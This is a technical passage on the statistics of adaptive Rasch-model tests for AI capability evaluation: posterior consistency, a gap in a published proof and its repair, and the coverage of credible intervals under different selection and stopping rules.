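The general theorem applies to independent observations with different distributions, such as answers to items of different difficulty. Its main requirement uses the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For any two abilities, the squared distance between the answer distributions must lie between c and C times the squared difference in ability, with the same positive constants c and C for all items. The lower limit ensures that every item helps distinguish the two abilities. An extremely hard item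 helps very little. At difficulty 8, a model of ability 0 succeeds 0.03% of the time and a model of ability 1 succeeds 0.09% of the time. If difficulties could grow without bound, no positive c would work for all items.

The general theorem also requires θ₀ to lie in the interior of the ability range and the prior density to stay above some positive number near θ₀. Yang and colleagues don't list either condition among their assumptions. Any ordinary continuous prior meets the density condition, and if θ₀ is at the edge of the range, widening the range slightly puts it in the interior.

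As the posterior concentrates around the true ability, the errors of its mean and median go to zero, so both estimates are consistent. Suppose abilities range from −4 to 4 logits, the true ability is 0, and 99% of the posterior probability lies within 0.1 of it. The remaining 1% can be at most 4 logits away, so the posterior mean is off by at most 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 4, or about 0.14. The median is off by at most 0.1. To show that the posterior mode is consistent, Yang and colleagues also assume that the logarithm of the prior density is concave, which gives the posterior a single peak.

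Theorem 4.2 extends the result to adaptive tests. The posterior mean and median converge in probability to θ₀ under any selection rule, Bayesian or not, that picks difficulties from a bounded set.

### The gap in the proof

Yang and colleagues extend the result for fixed items to adaptive items by splitting the randomness of a test into two parts: the infinite sequence of difficulties that the test ends up using, and the answers conditional on that sequence. They apply the fixed-item result to each sequence and then average over all sequences.

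This is incorrect because the answers, given the whole sequence of difficulties, don't have the same distribution as in a fixed test. Later difficulties reveal earlier answers. For example, a rule might start at difficulty 0, then move up half a logit after a right answer and down half a logit after a wrong one. If the first four difficulties are 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, then the first three answers must have been right, right and wrong. Given these difficulties, the probability of those three answers is 100% in the adaptive test, but for a model of ability 0 in a fixed test it is 0.50 × 0.38 × 0.73, or 14%.

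The proof's claim is false for some sequences. Suppose the same rule caps the difficulty at 3 and repeats 3 after a right answer there. The sequence 0, 0.5, 1.0 and so on up to 3, followed by 3 forever, can arise only if every answer is right, so the posterior mean goes to the top of the ability range whatever the true ability is. In a fixed test with these difficulties, a model of ability 0 would fail 95% of the items of difficulty 3, and the estimate would converge to 0.

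The adaptive test produces that sequence with probability zero, so the example does not refute the theorem. But a proof has to show that all the misleading sequences together have probability zero, and the conditioning step assumes this instead of proving it.

The paradox that Mislevy and Chang resolved also arises because the product formula does not describe how the answers vary once the later items are known. Wang and colleagues also write local independence as a product conditional on all the items chosen, which has the same defect if taken literally. Their proof is still sound, because it uses the assumption for one answer at a time, given only what came before.

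### A repair

Theorem 4.2 is still true. The argument below is this report's own, not a published proof, but it starts from a proposition of Wang and colleagues that the score is a martingale with bounded steps under any selection rule.

The score S is the sum of xⱼ − pⱼ at the true ability θ₀. Given the record so far, each term has mean zero and variance pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), which is at most ¼. S is therefore a martingale, and its steps are uncorrelated, so after n items chosen by any selection rule, its variance is at most n/4 and its standard deviation at most ½√n.

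If abilities and difficulties are bounded, the distance between any ability and any item's difficulty also has a maximum. Every item therefore provides at least a fixed amount of information, κ, at every ability in the range. If the maximum distance is six logits, κ is 0.0025. After n items, the total information is at least κn, even if the selection rule picks the least informative items in the bank.

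The second derivative of the log-likelihood is minus the total information. The log-likelihood is therefore concave, and it curves downward at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature κn:

log L(θ) − log L(θ₀) ≤ S(θ − θ₀) − ½κn(θ − θ₀)².

The term with S can favour a wrong ability, but its size grows only like √n, while the term that penalizes wrong abilities grows like n. Take any margin ε. The probability that S lies between −¼κnε and ¼κnε approaches one as n grows. Whenever it does, the inequality gives

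L(θ) ≤ L(θ₀) × exp(−¼κnε²)

for every ability θ at least ε away from θ₀.

It remains to show that the likelihood near θ₀ does not collapse as quickly. Since no Rasch item has information above ¼, the log-likelihood cannot curve more sharply than a parabola with curvature n/4. For the same values of S, the likelihood therefore stays above L(θ₀) × exp(−⅛κnε²) at all abilities within κε of θ₀. Let q be the prior probability of that small neighbourhood. The posterior probability of abilities more than ε from the truth is then at most

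exp(−⅛κnε²) / q,

which goes to zero because q is positive and does not depend on n. So the posterior concentrates on θ₀, and the posterior mean and median are consistent, as Theorem 4.2 states. The argument conditions only on the past, so it does not matter what later difficulties reveal.

The same method gives the rate at which the posterior narrows, which Theorem 4.2 does not claim for adaptive tests. With high probability, |S| ≤ K√n for some constant K, and the likelihood at θ = θ₀ + t/√n is then at most exp(K|t| − ½κt²) times the likelihood at θ₀. This bound does not depend on the number of items, and neither does a matching lower bound near θ₀. If the prior density is bounded above, and bounded away from zero near θ₀, the posterior therefore narrows at the rate 1/√n under any selection rule with bounded difficulties.

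Concavity also makes the bound on abilities unnecessary for consistency. Once the concave log-likelihood has dropped below its value at θ₀, it keeps falling as ability moves away from θ₀. So it is enough to bound the information between θ₀ − ε and θ₀ + ε, because the likelihood can only be smaller at more distant abilities. Consistency therefore holds under the full standard normal prior.

These inequalities are far too loose to guide a real test. With a maximum distance of six logits, combining them with Hoeffding's inequality for martingales with bounded steps shows that about 19 million items are enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, that nearly all of the posterior lies within half a logit of the truth. The bound is so weak because it allows for a rule that always picks the worst possible item. With well-matched items, the standard error is 0.2 logits after 100 items.

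### Why consistency does not give coverage

Yang and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates around the true ability, and at what rate. They call this a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, but it is weaker than that name suggests because they do not prove that the posterior becomes normal, or anything about the coverage of credible intervals. Their simulation of 30-item tests measures the squared error of the estimates, not coverage.

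A mistake in record-keeping shows how much room this leaves. Suppose an evaluator accidentally enters every answer twice. The likelihood is squared, so its peak stays where it was, but the posterior behaves as if there were twice as much information. In a long test, its standard deviation is too small by a factor of √2. The posterior still converges on the true ability at the rate 1/√n, and its mean and median are still consistent. But the 95% interval contains the true ability only 83% of the time. If every answer goes in four times, the figure is 67%. A longer test doesn't help, because the width of the interval and the error of its centre shrink together. (These percentages come from the normal approximation, not from a published result.)

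A concentration rate of 1/√n determines the posterior's width only up to a constant factor, and coverage depends on that factor. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives the factor by showing that the posterior variance equals one divided by the information.

The argument above can show that the posterior is approximately normal for an adaptive Rasch test. Under the Rasch model, the third derivative of the log-likelihood grows no faster than n, so the parabola becomes accurate over the narrow range where the posterior lies. But this result describes only the posterior for one set of observed responses. Coverage also requires the centre of the posterior to vary from one test to the next with the same variance as the posterior itself, and the ordinary central limit theorem doesn't guarantee this under adaptive selection. Chang and Ying proved it for maximum-information selection at the maximum-likelihood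 estimate, but many Bayesian tests select items using the posterior mean or the whole posterior. Du and colleagues study the requirement for adaptive data in general.

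## When does a normal-looking posterior also give correct coverage?

After a long adaptive test, a 95% credible interval has correct coverage if two conditions hold: the posterior is close to a normal curve with variance 1/I, where I is the total information, and the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ varies from run to run like a normal variable with the same variance. Under the Rasch model, the first condition holds for every selection rule that keeps difficulties within bounds. Whether the second holds depends on the selection rule and the stopping rule.

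### The shape of the posterior

The following derivation applies standard steps to an adaptive Rasch test and does not come from a published paper. Write I(θ) for the sum of p(1 − p) over the items given so far, and I for its value at θ̂. The slope of p(1 − p) in θ is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is never larger in size than p(1 − p) itself. Moving u logits along the ability scale therefore changes the total information by a factor of at most e^|u|. The log-likelihood has slope zero at θ̂ and curvature −I(θ), so

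log L(θ̂ + u) = log L(θ̂) − ½Iu² + error, with |error| ≤ I(e^|u| − 1 − |u| − ½u²).

For small u, the bound on the error is about I|u|³/6. If we measure the distance from θ̂ in standard errors by setting u = t/√I, the parabola becomes −½t² and the error is at most about |t|³/(6√I), which goes to zero as the information I grows.

After 100 items whose difficulties all equal the ability estimate, the information I is 25 and two standard errors are 0.4 logits. At that distance from the estimate, the parabola puts the log-likelihood 2 below its peak, and the exact drop is 1.99. For other sets of items with the same total information, the parabola's error may be larger, but the bound limits it to 0.3.

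The parabola may fit the log-likelihood poorly far from θ̂, but the log-likelihood is concave, so the tails hold almost no posterior probability. The prior's effect also vanishes if its density is bounded everywhere and is continuous and positive at the true ability θ₀. The posterior therefore approaches N(θ̂, 1/I) in total variation, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any set of abilities goes to zero.

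The argument needs only that θ̂ converges to θ₀ and that I grows without limit, and bounded difficulties guarantee both.

Statisticians have proved similar results for dependent data. Borwanker, Kallianpur and Prakasa Rao (1971), in *The Bernstein-Von Mises Theorem for Markov Processes*, treated processes whose next state depends only on the current one. *Chris Heyde's Contribution to Inference in Stochastic Processes* credits Heyde and Johnstone with a 1979 theorem for stochastic processes in general, and Sweeting and Adekola gave another in 1987. *An asymptotic theory of Bayesian inference for time series* (1996) dropped assumptions about stationarity and rates of convergence. Theorems of this kind typically require that the information barely changes over a small neighbourhood of the true value, which the factor e^|u| guarantees in the Rasch model.

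Du and colleagues nevertheless describe their theorem as the first of its kind for adaptively collected data, because the earlier extensions they cite require a bound on the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix. These eigenvalues are roughly the amounts of information about the best-measured and worst-measured combinations of the unknowns. Adaptive experiments often violate the bound because they rarely try options that look bad. A Rasch test has a single unknown, so the ratio is always 1.

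### What coverage requires

In a long test the credible interval is approximately θ̂ ± 1.96/√I. It contains θ₀ exactly when

Z = (θ̂ − θ₀)√I

lies between −1.96 and 1.96. Coverage is therefore 95% if Z has a standard normal distribution across runs, which the normal shape of the posterior after a single run does not guarantee.

The score S, the slope of the log-likelihood at θ₀, connects the two. Near θ₀ the slope changes at the rate −I and reaches zero at θ̂, so S ≈ I(θ̂ − θ₀) and

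Z ≈ S/√I.

Calculating the information at θ̂ rather than θ₀ makes no difference here, since Wang and colleagues proved that the ratio of the two information values goes to one under any selection rule with bounded item parameters.

When the items are fixed in advance, I(θ₀) is a fixed number and the central limit theorem makes S/√I approximately normal. In an adaptive test, the same answers determine both S and I. If S and I tend to be high together or low together, S/√I need not be normal.

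This cannot happen if the test is stable. A test is stable if some sequence of numbers v₁, v₂, …, fixed before the test, satisfies I/vₙ → 1 in probability as the number of items n grows. The martingale central limit theorem then implies that S/√vₙ converges to a normal distribution, and S/√I has the same limit because I/vₙ → 1. Du and colleagues trace the condition to a 1982 paper by Lai and Wei on regression.

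Stable information per item is sufficient for correct coverage but not necessary. Suppose the first answer determines which items follow. A model that gets it right receives only items at its own ability, with information 0.25 each, while a model that gets it wrong receives only items three logits away, with information 0.045 each. The information per item then depends on one chance event, so it doesn't settle on a predictable value. But the items within each branch are fixed, so Z is approximately normal in both branches and coverage is correct.

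### Normal posteriors with wrong coverage

Du and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns linear models with normal noise. At each step an experimenter chooses a vector x, by any rule based on past data, and observes β·x plus noise of known variance σ², where β is a vector of unknowns. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the chosen vectors. The theorem requires the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX to grow without limit, and the ratio of the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest eigenvalue to go to zero. The prior must have a continuous density that is positive at the true β. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with variance matrix σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹.

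Theorem 1 does not require stability, so it also covers cases in which the usual interval is known to fail. In an example from Lai and Wei, there is one unknown, β, and each observation serves as the next x. If β is 1, the observations form a random walk, and the information is proportional to the sum of its squared positions. That sum can differ greatly between two runs of the same length, however long they are. The estimate is not asymptotically normal, but Theorem 1 still applies, so the Bayesian interval agrees with the usual frequentist one and neither is guaranteed its nominal coverage.

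Du and colleagues also treat bandits, in which an experimenter repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, to learn about their average outcomes. Efficient algorithms try the inferior arms only about log n times in n steps, too rarely for Theorem 1 to apply. Another theorem requires only that the number of times each arm is tried grow without limit, and that the prior density be bounded, and continuous and positive at the truth. A further theorem extends the result to arms with right-or-wrong outcomes.

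The clearest failure occurs with Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the best. Suppose two arms have equal means and the algorithm updates its probabilities only once, after a first batch. Chance differences in that batch determine each arm's share of the second batch, and this share stays unpredictable however large the batches are. If one arm is better, the share becomes predictable, because a large first batch is enough to identify the better arm.

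Du and colleagues simulated this design 200,000 times for each difference in means, with 10,000 observations per batch. The 95% credible interval for the difference had the right coverage except when the difference was near zero, where coverage was too high at some values and too low at others. The posterior was closest to normal when the difference was exactly zero, so checking that a posterior looks normal would not have detected the problem. Coverage averaged over a prior that includes this region must still be correct, which may be why there are errors in both directions.

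The paper's abstract states that Bayesian intervals are not frequentist-valid when stability fails. The branching test shows that this is too strong as a general rule. The examples do establish that coverage can fail, and the paper is still right to advise against assuming that Bayesian intervals from adaptive data are frequentist-valid.

None of these theorems covers the Rasch model. All Rasch items share one unknown ability, so a bank with ten difficulties differs from a bandit with ten right-or-wrong arms, where each arm has its own unknown. Du and colleagues list several obstacles to more general models: bounding the tails of the posterior, handling information that grows at different rates in different directions, and showing that the error of the estimate is comparable to its standard error. The Rasch model avoids all of them because concavity controls the tails, there is only one direction,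 and the bounds used in the repaired consistency proof show that the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

### Why maximum-information selection is stable

Under maximum-information selection from a rich bank, the item difficulties converge to θ₀ along with the ability estimate. The chance p of a right answer therefore converges to ½, and the information in each new item converges to ¼. The average information per item then also converges to ¼. Chang and Ying write this as 4I/n → 1, which is stability with vₙ = n/4.

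Matching items to the estimated ability instead of the true ability loses little information. An item whose difficulty is d logits from the true ability gives about d²/16 less information than the maximum. After k items the estimate is typically off by 2/√k logits, so the next item loses about 1/(4k). Over 100 items the losses add up to roughly 1.3, out of a maximum total information of 25.

Stability also holds when the bank is sparse. Suppose the only difficulties are −2 and 2 and the model's ability is 0. The rule may switch between the two difficulties forever, but every item gives information 0.105. In general, the maximum information available from a bank varies continuously with ability. Wang and colleagues use this continuity to prove that the average information converges under maximum-information selection.

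The same reasoning applies to Bayesian rules that Chang and Ying's theorem leaves out. The posterior mean converges to θ₀, so a rule that picks the difficulty nearest to the posterior mean reaches the same information per item in the limit. A rule that uses posterior-weighted information does too, because the posterior narrows around θ₀ and the weighted average approaches the information at θ₀. For all these rules, the credible interval from a fixed-length test has 95% coverage in the limit at every fixed ability.

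### A rule that fails at a threshold

Stability can fail if the information per item jumps when the ability estimate crosses the true ability. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether models exceed a capability threshold c but has few items of difficulty c. To save them, the selection rule gives these items only while the estimate is at or above c, and otherwise gives items three logits easier. The model being tested has ability exactly c.

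The score S is positive when the estimate is above c and negative when it is below, so its sign determines the next item:

| Current estimate | Chance of a right answer | Change in S if right | Change in S if wrong | Standard deviation of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At or above c | 50% | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Below c | 95% | +0.05 | −0.95 | 0.21 |

The average change is zero in both rows, as it must be for a martingale. But S moves faster when it is above zero than when it is below, so it spends more time below zero.

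Keilson and Wellner (1978), in *Oscillating Brownian Motion*, studied the continuous version of such a process, a Brownian motion whose standard deviation is σ₊ above zero and σ₋ below. If it starts at zero, it is above zero at any later time with probability σ₋/(σ₊ + σ₋). Applying this formula to our test, which their paper does not do, gives 0.21/(0.50 + 0.21), or about 30%. So in a long test the estimate ends above the true ability in about 30% of runs, compared with 50% if Z were normal. If the evaluator swapped the two kinds of item, the figure would be about 70%.

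Keilson and Wellner proved convergence to this process only for special random walks, such as those that never move more than one unit at a time, and asked whether zero means and finite variances were enough. *A functional limit theorem for lattice oscillating random walk* (Peigné and Vo, 2023) proves a more general result for walks on evenly spaced points, under some additional conditions. According to *Local limit theorem for the Kemperman's oscillating walk* (Elvey Price, Peigne and Wachtel, 2026), later work implies convergence on such points whenever the means are zero and the variances finite. Placing the easy items 2.94 logits below the threshold makes the chance of success exactly 95%, so every change in S is a multiple of 0.05. The 30% follows because S must have mean zero and its typical size is 2.4 times as large above zero as below, so it must be below zero 2.4 times as often.

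The information per item does not converge to a constant as the test gets longer. By Keilson and Wellner's formula for the time spent above zero, the estimate is above the threshold less than 0.5% of the time in a tenth of long runs, and the information per item in those runs is under 0.047. In another tenth, the estimate is above the threshold more than 88% of the time, and the information per item is over 0.22. The posterior is still close to N(θ̂, 1/I) in every long run.

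Keilson and Wellner's results together imply that the 95% interval still has about 95% coverage in the limit, with 2.7% of intervals entirely below the true ability and 2.1% entirely above. The errors are larger near the middle of the distribution. The 50% interval should miss 25% of the time on each side, but it lies below the true ability in 30% of runs and above it in 17%. An evaluator would report that this borderline model is "more likely than not" above the threshold in only 30% of runs.

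As with Thompson sampling, the failure is confined in the long run to a special case, here a model whose ability equals the threshold c. If the ability differs from c, the estimate eventually stays on one side of c and the information per item stabilizes. But in a test of ordinary length, a model within about one standard error of c behaves much like one exactly at c, and these are the models for which the evaluator most needs a reliable answer.

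### Stopping at a target standard error

A stopping rule also affects the total information I. If the test ends once the standard error falls to 0.25, the evaluator has in effect fixed I at 16 in advance. The last item adds at most 0.25 to I, so I ends between 16 and 16.25. As the target standard error shrinks, this overshoot becomes negligible relative to I, and the test is stable by construction.

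This even fixes the threshold rule. Its runs would then last from 64 items, if the estimate stayed above the threshold, to 354, if it stayed below. But S would accumulate about the same variance in every run, so Z would be approximately normal, and the borderline model's estimate would end above the threshold about half the time.

In a short test the stopping rule does a little harm, because the evaluator has to calculate the information at the estimate θ̂ instead of the true ability θ₀. Suppose a model of ability 3 takes a test whose hardest items have difficulty 2. If the estimate is 2.7, each of these items appears to give information 0.222, and the test would stop after about 72 of them. If the estimate is 3.3, each appears to give 0.168, and the test would stop after about 95. Runs that underestimate the model therefore tend to stop earlier, before later answers can correct the error.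 The effect fades as the target gets smaller.

### Stopping when the interval excludes a threshold

Continuing until the answer looks clear is much more dangerous. Suppose the evaluator stops as soon as the 95% interval lies entirely above or below c, and the model's ability is exactly c. Every run that stops for this reason ends with an interval that misses the true ability. Each check amounts to a 5% significance test of whether ability equals c, so additional checks increase the chance of wrongly excluding c.

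Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). For normal data with equal amounts of new information between checks, the chance of at least one false result at the 5% level is as follows:

| Number of checks | Chance of a false result |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

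If an evaluator checks after 25, 50, 75 and 100 well-matched items, coverage at the threshold falls from 95% to about 87%. If the test had no maximum length, the interval would eventually exclude the threshold with probability one, and coverage there would be zero.

Checking after every item does less harm at first than the table suggests, because a few right-or-wrong answers can produce only a few different results. Armitage and colleagues calculated this case exactly. R-bloggers' *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated 10,000 runs, comparing the number of successes after each trial with the extremes of a binomial distribution, and reproduced nearly all their values to the first significant figure. The same calculation applies to a Rasch test with every item at the threshold c, because a model of ability c gets each item right with probability ½. A direct count of the possible records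 shows that an exact 5% test after every item gives a false result in 5.5% of runs by item 10 and 13% by item 30.

As in the two-ability example, coverage is still correct when averaged over a correct prior, but it is too low for some models, here mostly those near the threshold.

If the evaluator fixes the number of checks in advance, a stricter significance level at each check can offset the error added by repeated checking. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports McPherson's calculation that using a 1.07% significance level at each of ten checks keeps the overall error at 5%. The evaluator would then stop only when a 98.9% interval excluded the threshold. With always-valid intervals, the evaluator doesn't need to plan the checks.

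Fixing the test length does not protect coverage if the selection rule can effectively end the test early. Suppose the test always has 100 items, but the rule switches to items six logits from the estimate once the interval excludes the threshold. Each of these items gives information of only 0.0025, so 50 of them add half as much as one well-matched item. The interval barely moves after the switch, and later responses have almost no chance of correcting a false result.

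## How accurate are the intervals after 30 to 100 items if every assumption holds?

The limit theorems do not establish how long a test must be for its intervals to have their stated coverage. As a favourable baseline, suppose the difficulties are known, the Rasch curve is correct, the answers are independent given ability, the evaluator fixes the length in advance, and the bank has an unused item at every difficulty. The figures below are direct calculations unless a study is named.

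### The best possible precision

If every item's difficulty matches the model's true ability, the standard error is 2/√n logits, which is 0.37 at 30 items and 0.20 at 100, and reaches 0.10 only at 400.

Suppose a model's estimated ability equals the difficulty of a middling item in the bank, so its estimated chance of solving such an item is 50%. After 30 items, the 95% interval for ability extends 0.72 logits each way, which corresponds to a chance of 33% to 67%. After 100 items the range is 40% to 60%, and after 400 it is 45% to 55%.

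Comparisons between models are even less precise, because both estimates have errors. If each of two models answers 30 items perfectly matched to its ability, their estimated abilities must differ by about 1.0 logit before a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. With a difference that large, the stronger model would solve 73% of the items that the weaker one solves half the time. With 100 items each, the required difference is 0.55 logits.

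### What a standard normal prior does to coverage

Let I be the total information, here n/4, and treat the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ as normal with mean θ and variance 1/I. Combining it with an N(0,1) prior gives a normal posterior with

mean = θ̂ × I/(I + 1) and variance = 1/(I + 1).

After 30 items, the Fisher information I is 7.5. The posterior standard deviation is 1/√8.5 = 0.34, and the posterior mean is 0.88 θ̂, so the prior shrinks the estimate 12% toward zero.

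For a model of ability 3, the posterior mean is 2.65 on average, which is 0.35 too low. It varies between runs with a standard deviation of √I/(I + 1) = 0.32. The interval extends 1.96 × 0.343 = 0.67 on each side, so it reaches 3 only if the posterior mean is at least 2.33. That cutoff is 0.99 standard deviations below the average, and a normal variable exceeds such a cutoff 84% of the time. Coverage is therefore 84%. The same steps give the other entries:

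| True ability | Average pull after 30 items | Coverage, 30 items | Coverage, 100 items | Coverage, 400 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00 | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 91% | 94% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 84% | 91% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.47 | 73% | 88% | 93% |

Negative abilities have the same coverage as positive ones. A simple approximation reproduces the table to within about two percentage points:

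coverage ≈ 95% + 11.5 × (1 − θ²)/I percentage points.

The coverage error is inversely proportional to the number of items and grows with the square of the distance from the prior mean. It is zero at one logit from the mean. In a standard normal population, the average of θ² is 1, so the errors cancel and average coverage stays at 95%, as it must when the prior is correct. Only 0.3% of such a population lies beyond ±3, but new AI models may tend to have abilities far above the prior mean. At ability 3, the test needs about 370 perfectly matched items to bring coverage within one percentage point of 95%.

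### Errors on one side

When the interval misses a high true ability, it is nearly always too low. At ability 3 after 30 items, the whole interval lies below the true value in 16% of runs and above it in fewer than 0.1%. Underestimating is the worse error for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model has passed a dangerous level of capability.

Bias in the posterior affects statements about one side of a threshold more than it affects the 95% interval. Suppose the threshold and the model's ability are both exactly 2. After 30 items, the posterior puts most of its probability below the threshold in 77% of runs, compared with half for an unbiased method. After 100 items, it still does so in 66% of runs. The two-sided 95% interval loses only four percentage points of coverage at this ability after 30 items, because the posterior's downward shift adds misses on one side and removes them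 on the other.

Liu and Yang (2018), in *Bootstrap-Calibrated Interval Estimates for Latent Variable Scores in Item Response Theory*, found an even larger effect in simulations of a fixed 36-item test at five true abilities from −2 to 2. They checked how often the true ability fell below various quantiles of the posterior. With an N(0,1) prior, this frequency was furthest from the nominal level at ability −2, where the difference reached about 40 percentage points for quantiles between 40% and 50%. Their items differed in discrimination and allowed lucky guesses, which make answers less informative at low ability, so the prior had more influence than in a well-matched Rasch test. They also estimated the item properties from 250 or 500 simulated test-takers. The larger sample did not fix the problem, because the short test and the strong prior caused it.

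### Priors chosen to match coverage

An evaluator can choose a prior for its coverage instead of for its fit to a population. Liu, Hannig and Pal Majumder (2019), in the supplementary material to *Second-Order Probability Matching Priors for the Person Parameter*, derive a formula that shows how. Let q be the posterior quantile at level α, such as 50% or 97.5%. In terms of total information, the first part of their expansion is

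P(θ ≤ q) ≈ α + φ(z) × [(π′/π)/√I + (1/√I)′].

Here z is the standard normal quantile at level α, φ is the normal density, π is the prior density, and a prime denotes the derivative with respect to θ. All terms in the brackets are evaluated at the true ability.

For an N(0,1) prior, π′/π is −θ. If the information is the same at every ability, the second term in the brackets is zero. For a true ability of −2 and 30 well-matched items, the formula gives a posterior median above the true ability in 79% of runs, close to the 77% from the normal calculation. The correction is the same at the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles because φ is equal at −1.96 and 1.96, so it cancels from the coverage of a central 95% interval. The errors that remain in the table are smaller, of order 1/n.

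The term in brackets is zero at every ability if the prior is proportional to √I (Jeffreys' prior). When all items have the same difficulty, using this prior is equivalent to adding half a right answer and half a wrong one to the record. The N(0,1) prior carries as much information as four perfectly matched items.

In Liu and Yang's simulations, Jeffreys' prior improved coverage substantially, especially for abilities far from zero. Coverage was still too low at abilities 1 and 2 when they calibrated the items on only 250 test-takers. They recommend Jeffreys' prior for estimating an individual's true score, and the normal prior for describing a population whose abilities are actually normally distributed.

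The proof by Liu and colleagues assumes independent answers to fixed items, so it does not cover adaptive tests. If their formula for the matching prior also holds for adaptive tests, that prior is nearly flat when the item bank is rich, because n items then give about n/4 units of information about a model of any ability. Under the normal approximation, a flat prior gives 95% coverage at every ability. Compared with a standard normal prior, it makes the interval 6% wider after 30 items and raises the average squared error over a standard normal population from 0.118 to 0.133. These increases seem acceptable when the interval is about one particular model.

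### Why real tests do worse

The first items are often badly matched to the model's ability. For example, a model of ability 3 might get its first three items at difficulties 0, 0.5 and 1.0, which together give 0.22 of information, less than one matched item would. A rough calculation along the average path of such a test gives about 5.6 of information after 30 items, instead of the 7.5 from 30 matched items. The standard error is then 0.42 instead of 0.37, and the prior pulls the estimate down by somewhat more than 0.4 logits. Models near the prior mean lose much less information because their first items are already well matched.

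A bank may also have no items at the needed difficulty. If the hardest items have difficulty 1, each provides only 0.105 units of information about a model of ability 3, so matching 30 well-targeted items would take 71 of them. This problem does not go away as the test gets longer, and it is most severe for the strongest models.

Discrete scores cause a third problem. If 30 items all have difficulty 1, only 31 scores are possible, from 0 to 30, and each produces one interval. With an N(0,1) prior, the interval after five wrong answers ends at about 3.01, so it covers a model of ability 3.00 but not one of ability 3.02. Five wrong answers are a common result for such models, so coverage drops from 86% to 73% between those two abilities. The normal approximation gives 71% at ability 3 and does not show the jump.

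Because the number of correct answers is a whole number, coverage can also fall slightly as a test gets longer. If every item's difficulty equals the true ability and no prior is used, the interval θ̂ ± 1.96 standard errors has an exact coverage of 95.7% with 30 items and 94.3% with 100. In an adaptive test, the difficulties vary between runs, which produces many more possible intervals and should smooth out most of these jumps.

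### Simulations of Bayesian adaptive tests

Bock and Mislevy, in *Adaptive EAP Estimation of Ability in a Microcomputer Environment*, simulated 100 adaptive tests at each ability from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.2. (EAP stands for "expected a posteriori", another name for the posterior mean.) They used a standard normal prior and an ideal bank, but their item model allowed for guessing. Each test stopped when the posterior standard deviation reached 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2.

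At each ability, the estimates varied between runs by almost exactly the posterior standard deviation. Bock and Mislevy took this as support for treating the posterior standard deviation as a standard error. But the estimates were also biased towards zero, because tests of extreme abilities start near the middle and their final estimates tend to fall a little short of the true value.

For the two stricter targets, they report a bias of at most about 0.1 for 95% of the population. They also report that at a target of 0.3, the average estimate rose by about 0.9 for each unit of true ability. A slope of exactly 0.9 would mean a bias of nearly 0.2 at the edges of that 95% range. The normal approximation gives a similar figure, and at ability 3 it gives a bias of 0.27 and coverage of 87%. So a standard deviation of the right size does not guarantee correct coverage.

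How much the prior's bias matters depends on how the evaluator uses the estimates. Bock and Mislevy note that selection among candidates remains fair if everyone is measured with the same prior and to the same precision, because people of equal ability then have equal bias. The same reasoning applies to ranking AI models, but not to comparing a model with a fixed capability threshold, because the prior moves the model's estimate but not the threshold.

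The simulation by Yang and colleagues is closer to the setting of their theorems. They compared their expected-loss rule with maximum-information selection on simulated 30-item Rasch tests, with 100 runs at each of several abilities placed at quantiles of a normal distribution. Their rule had about the same mean squared error after ten items as maximum-information selection had after twenty. After 30 items, its error was still lower for most abilities but higher at the extremes.

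This does not show that the selection rule alone halves the length of a test, because the two methods also used different estimators. The Bayesian method had a prior, while the other used a version of maximum likelihood that keeps estimates finite. The information in a standard normal prior would by itself make ten items as informative as about fourteen without the prior. The rest of the gap probably comes largely from extreme early maximum-likelihood estimates, which lead the test to select badly matched items.

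The normal approximation also explains the result at extreme abilities. The mean squared error of the posterior mean is (I + θ²)/(I + 1)², compared with 1/I for maximum likelihood. After 30 matched items, the prior lowers this error if the ability is within about 1.5 logits of zero and raises it otherwise. About 14% of a standard normal population lies outside that range.

The simulation by Yang and colleagues does not show that the intervals reach their stated coverage at 30 items, because a small squared error does not guarantee that they are wide enough.

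### Short tests without a prior

Dropping the prior removes its pull towards zero, but the usual interval, θ̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, relies on a normal approximation. Doebler, Doebler and Holling (2013), in *Optimal and Most Exact Confidence Intervals for Person Parameters*, report that this approximation is often inadequate for short and medium-length tests, and that coverage in many cases falls below the stated level. One reason, according to *Faster Confidence Intervals for Item Response Theory via an Approximate Likelihood Profile*, is that the approximation assumes a symmetric distribution.

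When a model gets most of its items right, an exact interval extends much further above the ability estimate than below it. If a model gets 27 of 30 items of difficulty 0 right, its estimated ability is 2.20. The usual interval runs from 1.00 to 3.39, but an exact interval runs from 1.02 to 3.84, because 27 right answers out of 30 are much less likely at an ability well below the estimate than at one equally far above it.

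Each of Doebler and colleagues' alternative intervals contains every ability that a 5% hypothesis test would not reject given the observed answers. This method also works when θ̂ does not exist. For example, if a model gets all 30 items of one difficulty right, the exact interval starts 2.03 logits above that difficulty and has no upper end. The exact interval is wider than the usual one because its coverage is guaranteed. With 15 of 30 right, it extends 0.79 logits each way, compared with 0.72 for the usual interval.

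Exact intervals are harder to compute for an adaptive test than for a fixed one. With fixed items, the evaluator needs only the distribution of the number of right answers at each ability. In an adaptive test, the items depend on earlier answers, so the calculation must include every sequence of items and answers that the selection rule allows.

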